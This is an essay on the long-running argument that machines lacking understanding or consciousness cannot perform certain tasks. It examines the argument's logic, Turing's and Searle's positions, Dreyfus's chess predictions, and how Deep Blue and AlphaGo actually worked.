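# Underestimating AI Capability Because Systems Lack Understanding or Consciousness

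## The argument and the words it depends on

Since the first electronic computers, people have argued that because machines lack understanding, consciousness or real thought, there are things they will never do. Critics have applied this reasoning to chess, Go, translation and mathematics. Tyler Austin Harper made a recent version of the argument in a June 2025 essay in *The Atlantic* about large language models, the neural networks that learn by predicting the next piece of a text and that power chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models, he wrote, "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 reply in the magazine *The Argument*, reports that Harper has kept promoting his essay as a rebuttal to the claim that AI will transform employment in the short term.

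The quoted sentence is about minds, and the employment claim is about work. Getting from one to the other takes a connecting premise, and with that premise written in, the argument runs:

1. System S lacks mental property M.
2. Task T requires M.
3. So S will not do T.

The argument is valid, but its strength depends almost entirely on the second premise. Almost everyone agrees that a pocket calculator has no experiences, yet nobody infers that it will fail at long division, because nobody thinks long division requires experiences. Harper's sentence, taken alone, supplies only the first premise. He would still have to show which jobs need understanding, and that nothing less would do.

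People usually defend the second premise by pointing out that humans who do T have M. For example, a good translator understands both languages, so they conclude that translation requires understanding. But human translators are evidence about only one way of doing the task. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing asked whether machines might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does.

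An extreme counterexample is the machine, now usually called Blockhead, that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. It holds a prepared answer to every question an examiner might ask. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reports a consensus among philosophers that such a machine would not be intelligent, because it only looks things up. Yet it would pass any test made of questions and answers, so "T requires M" is not strictly true for tasks of that kind. A critic can still make the weaker claim that no machine anyone could actually build will do T without M. That may well be true of some tasks, but it is a claim about engineering and needs evidence about machines.

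If S later does T, at least one premise was false, and the success alone does not show which. A critic can still hold that S understands nothing and give up the premise that T requires understanding.

### What the missing property can be

Writers who say that a machine "doesn't understand" can mean very different things. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) criticizes people for using words like "understanding" and "meaning" in claims about capability "as if the use of such expressions requires no further clarification".

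Some people who make this argument mean that AI systems lack phenomenal consciousness, which is having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the system. Others mean that they lack semantic understanding, a grasp of what words refer to or what a speaker means. Someone with semantic understanding of a story about a restaurant knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while someone who only manipulates symbols knows just which shapes follow which. A system might have one without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions the possible view that running a program could create understanding without consciousness, and the converse possibility that a robot could have the consciousness of a dog but no grasp of language.

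Functional understanding is a more modest notion, which a system has if its internal structure lets it answer correctly across new and altered versions of a task. Researchers can test for this. Millière and Buckner describe SCAN, a 2018 dataset that pairs commands such as "jump twice" with sequences of actions. A network trains on some of the commands and is then tested on new combinations of the same words, or on longer sequences than it has seen. Early networks did much worse on the new combinations than on familiar ones. Later networks built on the Transformer, the design behind current language models, reached good to perfect accuracy on such tests, some of them with changes to the design or the training data. The early scores were real evidence that those networks lacked functional understanding, but poor evidence that later networks would lack it too.

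Other phrases, such as "mere search" and "autocomplete", describe how a system works rather than name a mental property. Speakers use the description as if it showed that M was absent, but whether it does depends on what the mechanism can produce.

One common use of "understand" makes the argument circular. If a critic counts a system as understanding arithmetic only when it gets arithmetic right, including on unfamiliar problems, then premise 2 is true by definition. But the critic cannot establish premise 1 without first finding out whether the system gets arithmetic right, which is what the argument was meant to predict. To make a prediction, the critic needs a sign of M that someone can check before the system attempts T. Performance on related tasks with altered details or an examination of the network's internals might provide one.

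Basing the argument on consciousness avoids the circularity, because the definition of consciousness does not mention success at anything, but premise 2 then needs separate support. The Argument accuses some critics of defining "intelligent" to mean "conscious", feeling sure that machines are not conscious, and then presenting their conclusion that machines are not intelligent as a finding about token prediction.

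### Turing's replies of 1950

Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. Millière and Buckner cite a 2023 study of a two-person version in which GPT-4 reached that mark, a couple of decades after Turing's date. Turing also answered nine objections, several of which have the form of the argument above.

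Turing took the "argument from consciousness" from a 1949 lecture by the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who would not agree "that machine equals brain" until a machine wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols". Turing replied that, on the strictest version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same standard would leave each of us unsure whether other people think, but in practice we adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He then imagined an oral examination in which a machine defends its sonnet. Asked whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", the machine answers that it would not scan. Asked about "a winter's day", which would scan, it answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. If the machine kept answering this well, Turing doubted that Jefferson would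 dismiss it as an "easy contrivance".

Jefferson could have kept his position even if a machine passed the oral examination, because the examination doesn't prove that anyone feels anything. Turing accepted that there was a mystery about consciousness, but denied that people had to solve it before answering his question about machines. More importantly for forecasting, Jefferson's condition doesn't predict what machines will be able to do. He could watch a machine write excellent sonnets without changing his position, because his condition was about what caused the sonnet.

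Turing discussed a group of predictions that he called "arguments from various disabilities". People who make them grant that machines can do everything mentioned so far but say that no machine will ever do X. His examples of X include using words properly, learning from experience, having a sense of humour, falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. Some of these are capabilities that an observer could check, and others are experiences. Turing noted that people usually offered no support for such claims, and he guessed that they were generalising from the thousands of machines they had seen, each ugly and fit only for one narrow purpose. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. He thought many of the limits came from the small storage of existing machines, and he treated the criticism that a machine cannot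 show much diversity of behaviour as just a complaint about storage. When he wrote, storage of even a thousand digits had until recently been rare.

Turing also noticed that explaining how a machine could do X rarely satisfied the critic, who found the method "really rather base" because it was mechanical. In that way, a claim that machines could not do X often turned back into the argument from consciousness.

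Ada Lovelace's objection is older. In a memoir that Turing dates to 1842, she wrote that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that this was a fair report of the evidence Lovelace had but did not settle what later machines could do. The Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine, including one that learns, if such a machine is possible.

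Turing answered the variant that a machine can never surprise us by saying that machines surprised him all the time. He thought the contrary view rested on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. His more substantial answer was the learning machine, which would start with something like a child's mind and be taught, partly by reward and punishment. The teacher of such a machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so it is odd to insist that the machine does only what someone knew how to order. In 1950 Turing had little evidence for this proposal. He had taught one small "child machine" a few things, but his methods were too unorthodox for this to count as a success, and he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments. He wrote that real support would come from waiting until the end of the century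 and running the experiment.

### The Chinese room

Thirty years later, the Berkeley philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument that computers do not understand. He was arguing against claims about a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man gets a burned hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program would answer no, although that fact is not in the story. Some people in the field claimed that the program literally understood the story.

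In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People pass him batches of Chinese writing, with English rules for matching symbols to other symbols by shape alone. He follows the rules and passes symbols out. The people outside call some of the batches a story and questions, and they call the symbols he returns answers. With practice and good rules, his answers become "absolutely indistinguishable from those of native Chinese speakers", but he still understands no Chinese. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough by itself for understanding.

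Many critics replied that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and walk outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand nothing. Others proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answered that the camera would only send him more symbols. The dispute continues, and much of it depends on whether one shares his intuition about the man in the room.

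For a forecast of capability it does not matter who wins. The room's answers are as good as a native speaker's because Searle stipulates that they are. If his argument works, it establishes premise 1 for every system that merely runs a program, however capable. It also undermines premise 2 for any task that a person can carry out in writing, since the man in the room does the task without the understanding. Searle wrote that he had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. (Decades later he did draw a conclusion about what machines would do, when he argued that superintelligent machines without consciousness pose no danger.)

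Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 3*, agree that Searle's thought experiment puts no limit on performance, but they try to derive predictions from the intuitions around it. If simulating understanding is harder for a machine that lacks it, then a project that uses brain-like components should, other things equal, beat one that uses ordinary programs. This forecast depends on the added assumption about difficulty, which is the weaker, practical form of premise 2. They also credit Searle with seeing that the symbolic programs of his day understood much less than labels such as "pick up" and "block" suggested. One reader objected that symbolic AI failed because of complexity, which Searle never discussed, and that the post stretched his argument beyond its scope. The post's author conceded the second point.

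### How game programs and language models work

"Mere search" and "autocomplete" refer to real mechanisms. A chess program that uses search starts from the current position and generates the legal moves, then the replies to each, then the replies to those. With about 30 moves available each time, looking four moves ahead (two by each side) gives 30⁴, or 810,000 positions, and every further move multiplies that by 30. The program therefore stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, a rule or network that gives each position a value without playing it out. It then works backwards from those values, assuming that it will pick the highest on its own turns and its opponent will pick the lowest, and plays the move with the best resulting value. Brute-force search examines very many continuations with little selection among them, while more selective programs use rules or learned judgements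 to drop most branches early.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in 1948 Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, a set of written instructions that a person could follow without knowing chess or realizing that the symbols stood for moves. How well it plays depends on the instructions and on how much calculation the person can get through.

A language model starts as a network with random parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Engineers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (GPT-4's tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics"). Given "The cat is on the", the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then changes the parameters slightly so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Repeating this over billions of steps produces a base model. The Argument gives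 an example from a weak base model, GPT-2, released in 2019. Given "who was the president in 1880", it continued the sentence with invented history instead of answering.

Developers therefore train the model further to follow instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers also train reasoning models, which write out long intermediate work before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says these models generate and compare several answers as they work, and reports large gains on hard mathematics, coding and science problems.

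Harper had written that models produce text by guessing which word is likely to follow another. The Argument calls this false of systems like ChatGPT, but that claim is too strong. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, points out that a language model in the strict sense is a function from a sequence of tokens to probabilities for the next one, and that further training does not change this form of output. Further training does change which continuations are more probable. "Likely to follow" describes a base model fairly well, but after the later training, the probabilities also reflect what people approved of and which answers were verified as correct.

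Even an accurate description of a system's mechanism does not alone show what the system cannot do. Millière and Buckner call the inference from such a description to a lack of ability the Redescription Fallacy. Their example is a piano, which is a collection of hammers striking strings and still produces harmony. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) asks why someone who wants the lowest-level description should stop at next-token prediction instead of saying that the models are "just number crunchers". Mechanism can still matter to a forecast. A critic might show that a search would have to examine more positions than any computer could, or that no amount of training on text could supply some fact that a task depends on. Such arguments rely on more than a label like "next-token predictor", and they may be right or wrong.

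To assess any past use of the argument, we therefore need to know what the critic claimed, what the claim predicted, what happened, and why. Working out what the claim predicted often takes some care. Jefferson's remark and Searle's 1980 paper predict nothing about performance, so the performance of later machines is not evidence against them. When a prediction failed, the explanation has to identify which premise was false, and in which sense of M. The machine may have done the task without the property, or it may have acquired more of the property than the critic thought possible.

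## Chess: from Dreyfus to Deep Blue

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus spent the summer of 1964 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, comparing forecasts like this with what programs could do. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he wrote that no chess program could yet play even amateur chess, with only two years left for Simon's prediction to come true.

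Dreyfus was right to doubt Simon's deadline. No computer won a regulation match against a reigning world champion until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, thirty years after the deadline. But Dreyfus also argued that good chess depends on a kind of awareness that digital computers lack, and Deep Blue's win was strong evidence against that claim.

### What Dreyfus said about chess

People often say Dreyfus claimed that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, trace this story to one sentence of his report, about a program that Simon wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw. In October 1960 the program lost a game in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Dreyfus was reporting only that game, but by 1997 *Newsweek* had turned his report into a "blunt" assertion about all computers, present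 and future.

Dreyfus's actual argument began with a transcript of a chess player thinking aloud. The player notices that his opponent has left a rook undefended, then works out what would follow from pushing a pawn. Dreyfus called the second activity "counting out", or going through the possibilities one by one. He did not think the player had found the rook that way. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a person considers well under 100 positions before a move, so the player could hardly have checked every piece and all its possible defenders. Something had drawn his attention to that part of the board, and Dreyfus called this "zeroing in". He explained it by what the psychologist William James had called the fringes of consciousness, as when we notice a ticking clock only because it stops. In chess, cues from all over the board make one area look promising or dangerous, although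 the player never examines them explicitly.

A computer could only count out possible continuations one by one, and in chess their number grows exponentially. Programmers tried to limit the search with heuristics, rules of thumb for dropping unpromising moves. Dreyfus objected that every known heuristic either discarded some good moves or left too many to examine. For example, a program should consider sacrificing its queen in exactly those positions where the sacrifice might work, and nobody had found a rule that identified them.

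Dreyfus held that computers lacked the ability to zero in and that good chess required it. Unlike Geoffrey Jefferson, he explained why this lack would affect performance. A program that could not zero in would have far too many continuations to examine. His phrase "fringe consciousness" refers both to an experience and to the function of choosing where to look. Only the function matters to the chess argument, so the argument would fail if a machine played well without performing that function, or by performing it some other way.

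Dreyfus's paper is inconsistent about how strong a limit he had in mind. He wrote that a computer could in principle solve any problem with explicit data and rules, and that for a finite formal game like chess his objection was "only a practical" one. Yet his table of intelligent activities lists chess and Go as "uncomputable games", which people play by "global intuition and detailed counting out". Elsewhere he argued that a program that evaluates positions needs a definition of danger. Whether a piece is in danger depends on things like who has the initiative and whether there is a forced mate, and these depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. Dreyfus thought that anyone who kept refining such definitions would end up in a loop, and that the limits of a heuristic chess program would then be "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice".

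In the paper's summary, Dreyfus predicted that significant developments in two areas of intelligent activity, one of which includes chess, "must await computers of an entirely different sort", and that the only existing prototype was the human brain. In the meantime he recommended partnerships between people and machines. He thought a chess player who zeroed in on an interesting area himself and then had a machine count out the alternatives would be a formidable opponent.

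### Mac Hack and Papert's attack

In 1967 Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt. Dreyfus lost badly. A computing newsletter reprinted the game and added only his own phrase about programs that could not play even amateur chess. Dreyfus complained that he had been stating a fact about existing programs, not making a prediction. He was right about that sentence, and his loss did not refute his theory.

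Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, replied that Dreyfus had drawn general conclusions from those facts, including that the boundary of what computers could do was "near". If Mac Hack was a significant development, Papert argued, Dreyfus had relied on a misleading kind of evidence. If it was not significant, because it played good tournament chess but not at champion level, then the boundary lay beyond the play of most people, and "near" was the wrong word.

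The memo is abusive in places, and Papert marked it as a draft not for distribution, but two of its objections are strong. One is that Dreyfus treated the failure of a particular method as evidence that no method would work. Nobody knew of an efficient way to play perfect chess, but nobody had proved that there wasn't one, so the question was still open, as Fermat's conjecture was at the time.

The other objection is that Dreyfus ignored quantities. He put checkers among the games that computers could handle and chess among those they could not, as if they differed in kind. Papert gave rough averages of 7 legal moves per position in checkers and 30 in chess, so the number of lines n moves deep is 7ⁿ in checkers and 30ⁿ in chess, and both grow exponentially. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program could explore all possibilities up to twenty moves deep, but 7²⁰ is about 80 quadrillion,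 which was also far beyond any computer of the time. Arthur Samuel's checkers program played well anyway. Dreyfus also did not ask what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. He drew his conclusions about all digital computers from what Papert called "the puny machines of the first decade of computer technology". Turing had made much the same point about storage in 1950.

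### The routes Dreyfus ruled out

Martin and Williams reconstruct the reasoning behind the word "uncomputable" as an argument by elimination. To play chess really well in practice, a computer would have to search the whole tree of possible moves, use a shortcut that makes searching the tree unnecessary, or use rules to prune the tree and then search what is left.

Tracing the whole tree is hopeless. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess.

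The game of nim illustrates the shortcut. Two players take turns removing matches from any one row, and whoever takes the last match wins. A computer called Nimrod, shown at the Festival of Britain in 1951, played nim without looking ahead. It treated the number of matches in each row as a binary number and moved so that every column of digits contained an even number of ones. For example, from rows of 3, 4 and 5 matches, the winning move is to take two from the row of 3. This leaves 1, 4 and 5, or 001, 100 and 101 in binary, and any move by the opponent breaks the pattern. Nobody has found a formula like this for chess, although Dreyfus gave no general argument that none exists.

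Dreyfus directed most of his criticism at the remaining option, pruning by rules. Shannon had already noticed that chess maxims hold only "other things being equal", and Dreyfus argued that an expert's skill lies partly in knowing when to break them. In later work for the US Air Force, he and his brother Stuart argued that novices follow explicit rules and play poorly, while experts respond to the particular position in ways that no set of rules captures.

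He may well have been right about experts. Joseph Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, told Horgan in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* that techniques that tried to mimic human judgment had "failed miserably", and that the team still had no idea how to do it. The interview took place in 1996, a few weeks after Deep Blue won a game against the world champion.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

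Like earlier chess programs, Deep Blue combined search with an evaluation function. It differed mainly in searching more moves ahead.

A common estimate is that a chess position has 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead (three by each side) gives 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, lines. A program can skip most of them. Suppose it has established that move A leaves it a pawn ahead against the best reply, and the first reply it examines to move B wins the program's queen for nothing. It can drop B without looking at the other replies, because one good reply is enough to make B worse than A. This is called alpha-beta pruning. If the program always tries the best move first, it needs to examine only 35³ + 35³ − 1 lines, which is 85,749. Real programs can't know the best move in advance, so they examine more lines than this, but they can guess which moves to try first. Deep Blue's chips tried captures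 first, starting with low-valued pieces taking high-valued ones.

Alpha-beta pruning differs from the heuristics that Dreyfus criticized, because it never discards a move that a full search to the same depth would have shown to be better. It doesn't stop the exponential growth either. In the best case it halves the exponent, so the same amount of work reaches twice as deep. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report that in three minutes the machine examined every line to an average depth of about 12 moves, counting each side's moves separately. Without pruning, 35¹² lines would have taken about 850 years at the average speed they measured in longer searches during the 1997 match, which was 126 million positions a second. In the best case for alpha-beta pruning, a search of that depth would take about half a minute. (These are rough figures, since they count only the final positions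 and leave out the extra searching described below.)

Deep Blue's speed came from special hardware. It had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chess chips. One processor searched the first few moves and passed the resulting positions to the other processors, which searched a little further and passed their positions to the chips. Each chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. The figure often quoted for the whole machine, 200 million positions a second, is about right for quiet positions. In sharp positions, with long sequences of threats, the speed was closer to 100 million.

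The program searched every line to a minimum depth to guard against simple errors, but it looked much further along lines in which one side kept making threats that the other had to answer. Campbell and colleagues wanted the uneven depth because strong human players calculate some lines deeper than any uniform search could reach.

A chip scored the position at the end of each line with an evaluation function that recognized over 8,000 features, such as king safety, pawn structure and trapped pieces, each with an adjustable weight. After Kasparov won the first match 4–2 in February 1996, the team judged the search good enough and spent most of its time on this function, partly in response to test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. The machine therefore contained a good deal of human chess knowledge, though people remember it for brute force. The loop that Dreyfus expected never became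 a problem, because the feature definitions could stay fairly crude. If the evaluation function missed a reason that a piece was in danger, the search would often find the capture a few moves later.

Deep Blue also had a database of 700,000 grandmaster games. According to Martin and Williams, when the position on the board had occurred in a stored game, the program gave a bonus to moves that players had chosen there. The bonus depended on things like how often they had played the move, how highly ranked they were and how their games had ended. Sometimes the program simply played a well-proven move and saved its calculating time for later.

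Martin and Williams argue that Dreyfus missed the possibility that a program could draw on a record of grandmasters' play, without the grandmasters having to put their skill into rules. This is a gap in his argument by elimination, but the database probably explains only a small part of Deep Blue's 1997 result. It helps when a position has occurred before, which happens mainly in the opening. Campbell and colleagues introduce the feature as a way for an earlier machine to make reasonable opening moves without a prepared opening book.

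Deep Blue mainly used an approach closer to the one Dreyfus had considered and dismissed. He assumed that rules would have to pick out promising moves about as well as an expert does, but a program that can examine billions of positions does not need rules nearly that good. Dreyfus wrote in a footnote that wherever anyone had compared programs with and without heuristics, in chess among other fields, the ones without had done at least as well. He used this against Simon's project of imitating human thought but did not ask what it implied for faster machines. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if someone made a machine like Belle, an earlier chess computer, about a thousand times faster.

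Simon made a related mistake. He and Dreyfus had disagreed about whether anyone could program human selectivity, but both had thought that strong chess needed it. In The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a *New York Times* story from February 1996, Simon said he had not understood that brute force, rather than selectivity, would bring computers level with people. Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team told Horgan that nobody in the mid-1950s would have guessed that playing close to the champion's level would require examining 100 million positions a second.

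### Brute force as an excuse

Douglas Hofstadter, a computer scientist at Indiana University, had made a bolder prediction than Dreyfus. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he speculated that no pure chess program would ever beat everyone. He thought programs that could do so would be "programs of general intelligence", which might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis revisited this passage after the 1996 match, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. He pointed out that Deep Blue could only produce "a next move of extraordinary quality" and could not even determine whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one.

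Davis still thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. That was not enough in 1997, when Kasparov lost the rematch. Davis had already written that the value of abstraction would stand even if the next program won. He may be right, but a claim that is compatible with either result does not predict anything about chess.

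Hofstadter changed his mind about chess. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't", he told the *New York Times* in 1996. He compared playing chess without thinking to flying without flapping your wings. He still believed that the machine didn't think, so it was reasonable, given the evidence, to give up the premise that chess requires thinking. But in the same interview he held that music and writing require a soul. This was a similar premise, and he gave no better reason to trust it than he had once had for chess. He later said similar things about translation.

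John Searle had never predicted that computers would fail at chess, so he had nothing to retract. He told the same reporter that chess is mathematically "a trivial game", because both players have perfect information and every position has an optimal move. A machine that played it better than people do was therefore no more important to him than a pocket calculator. Chess does have a solution in principle, but that was just as true in 1957, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov without being able to solve the game. Searle added that "in order to get human intelligence, you've got to be conscious", and asked whether the computer worried about its next move. The Spokesman-Review also reports that he called Deep Blue "a hunk of junk". None of these remarks helps predict which task a machine that lacks consciousness will fail at next.

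Critics argued in 1965 that computers would not play great chess because they relied on brute force, and by 1996 critics were discounting computers' great chess for the same reason. The two views are consistent, since a method might work and still involve no thought, and mostly different people held them. But together they ensure that no result in chess can count in the machine's favour. This is an example of what people now call the AI effect, the habit of no longer treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Even Chung-Jen Tan, who managed the Deep Blue team, told Horgan that the chess project "is not AI", and that a problem is called AI only until someone understands it well enough to reduce it to an algorithm.

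The day after Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the philosopher Daniel Dennett said on American television that it was time for the sceptics to start moving the goalposts. Dreyfus, who was on the same programme, answered that he had said from the beginning that computers could in principle play world-champion chess. Martin and Williams find that this does follow from his 1965 paper, but that he also called chess uncomputable there. He did not mention that second claim on the programme.

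Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who taught at Yale, also made a bad forecast, telling his students after the 1996 match that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he admitted this and then disputed the claim that Deep Blue showed no intelligence because it only searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must describe smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent. Presumably the brain works this way too, since no single neuron shows any intelligence. The computations of a truly intelligent computer would therefore look as blind as Deep Blue's.

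When people said that grandmasters don't examine 200 million positions a second, McDermott asked how they knew. They usually answered that grandmasters are not aware of doing so, which proves little, because we are unaware of almost everything that goes on in our minds. He agreed that grandmasters probably play differently from Deep Blue. Suppose, though, that much of their skill consists in comparing the current position with 10,000 they have studied. We call this insight because the right position "just occurs to them". If a computer did the same, we would see it checking the 10,000 positions and call it blind. McDermott also used Hofstadter's comparison with flight, but to argue the opposite. He said that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings.

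This reply shows only that Deep Blue's blind-looking parts are no evidence against its intelligence. McDermott agreed that Deep Blue was hardly intelligent, but because it was too narrow, which is a better reason. It could win a game of chess but could not recognize a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won.

The claim that Deep Blue was narrow can be checked, unlike the claim that it was blind, because a narrow machine fails at specific things. Deep Blue's design also explained its failures. Each chip generated moves with an 8 × 8 array of circuits, which Campbell and colleagues call "effectively a silicon chessboard", and the evaluation function recognized features such as passed pawns and rooks on the seventh rank. Someone who looked at this hardware in 1997 could predict quite safely what Deep Blue would fail at, such as holding a conversation, without deciding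 whether it thought.

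## Go: from brute force to AlphaGo

Two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (July 1997) explained why Deep Blue's brute-force approach would fail at Go. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to enclose territory and capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them. David Fotland, an engineer who had written one of the strongest Go programs, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go". He said, "You have to make a program play smart like a person." Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, thought it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans. He thought a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program within a few months.

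A computer beat one of the world's best players 19 years later. Fotland was right that Deep Blue's kind of search would not work, but wrong that the only alternative was to make a program play like a person.

### Why plain search failed

Go players have an average of about 250 legal moves per turn, according to Silver, Nham and colleagues (2016), who built the Go program AlphaGo. Looking six moves ahead means considering 250⁶, or about 244 trillion, lines of play, compared with 1.8 billion in chess. Alpha-beta pruning reduces the search, but not nearly enough. Even with perfect pruning, searching to Deep Blue's usual depth of 12 moves at its average speed would take about 45 days for each move in Go.

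Programmers also had no good evaluation function for Go. In chess, adding up the values of the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead. In Go, all the stones are identical, and a single move can lead to the loss of a large group. Strong players judge whether each group is "alive", meaning that the opponent cannot capture it, or "dead". This is easy when a group has two separate enclosed spaces, known as eyes, which make it safe, but often it depends on one stone. The New York Times estimated that a Go computer as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to search 14 moves ahead, and said this would bring no significant advantage because the computer could not evaluate the resulting positions.

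Fotland had followed his own advice. His program, The Many Faces of Go, recognized about 1,100 patterns, each suggesting certain moves, and used about 200 strategic ideas such as "attack a weak group". It seriously considered only 5 or 10 of the roughly 200 moves available on a typical turn. The results were poor. In August 1998 it played a game at the US Go Congress with a 29-stone handicap in its favour. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* presents this game as a severe test of a top program.

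In 2002 Fotland was still saying that a strong Go program would teach us more about making computers think like people than a strong chess program would. The Kurzweil Library's *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future* (2002) traces the remark to the New York Times. ChessBase's *Forget chess* replied that a "number-crunching brute force solution" would probably come first, as it had in chess. Neither predicted the method that produced the next big improvement.

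### Monte Carlo tree search

In August 2006 the Taipei Times (2006) wrote that chess programs "don't understand chess" and had just got better at crunching moves. It quoted Bob Myers, who ran a website about Go, on why the same approach would not work for Go. He estimated that evaluating a Go position took at least 100 times as long as evaluating a chess position, and that each turn offered four times as many moves. But that same year Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone won the 9-by-9 division of the Computer Go Olympiad using Monte-Carlo tree search, which needed no conventional evaluation function. *Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search* calls this a breakthrough and says the method came to dominate alpha-beta search in computer Go.

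Gelly and Silver (2011) explain that the key idea of Monte Carlo tree search is to simulate many thousands of random games from the current position. The program stores a tree of positions and records how often each side has won from each of them. In each simulation, it follows the most promising moves through the tree, while giving some weight to moves it has seldom tried, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. It adds that position and plays the game to the end, choosing moves more or less at random. It scores the finished game and updates the record of every position it passed through. In an example from Wikipedia's *Monte Carlo tree search*, White has won 11 of 21 simulated games. If White loses the next one, the record becomes 11 of 22.

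This works because a finished game of Go is easy to score, even when nobody can tell who is ahead midway through. Random players play badly, but if White wins 70 per cent of random games from one position and 40 per cent from another, the first is probably better for White. The method also saves computation because it runs few further simulations of moves with bad records.

These programs were stronger than earlier ones, although no person plays Go by imagining thousands of random games. Ten years after Deep Blue's win, Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown* reported that a new algorithm could beat strong human players. In 2013 Crazy Stone beat the professional Yoshio Ishida with a four-stone handicap. But according to Wikipedia, the best programs before AlphaGo had reached only about amateur 5-dan level and could not beat a professional without a handicap. In *Go-bot, go*, Schaeffer,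 Müller and Kishimoto (2014) suggested that randomness might finally let computers master the game, but randomness alone wasn't enough.

### AlphaGo's two networks

DeepMind's AlphaGo added two neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search. Google Research's *AlphaGo* explains that the policy network predicts the next move, so the search can concentrate on a few plausible ones. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search does not have to reach the end of the game. Silver and colleagues trained a 13-layer policy network on 30 million positions to predict human moves, then improved it by having it play against itself.

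The networks guide the search through a simple rule. At each position in the tree, AlphaGo chooses the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average result of the simulations that included that move. The bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. Suppose move A has a probability of 0.4 and nine visits, while move B has a probability of 0.1 and no visits. A's bonus is then proportional to 0.04 and B's to 0.1, so the search tries B next unless A's average result is sufficiently better. The search therefore starts with the moves the policy network rates highly, but can switch to others if the results are poor. When AlphaGo reaches a new position, it combines the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game.

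In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought such a result was at least a decade away. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1, losing only the fourth game. Wikipedia's *Computer Go* reports that in May 2017 it also beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world.

According to the 1997 article, decent Go required recognizing subtle patterns and drawing on intuitive knowledge, "the hallmark of human intelligence". This was partly right, since AlphaGo did need something that worked like intuition. Its policy network does what Dreyfus called "zeroing in" by selecting a few moves worth examining before the search examines any. But Dreyfus and Fotland had both assumed that programmers would have to write this skill as rules. DeepMind's programmers instead wrote a procedure that could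 learn from examples, so they did not need to know how strong players recognize a good move.

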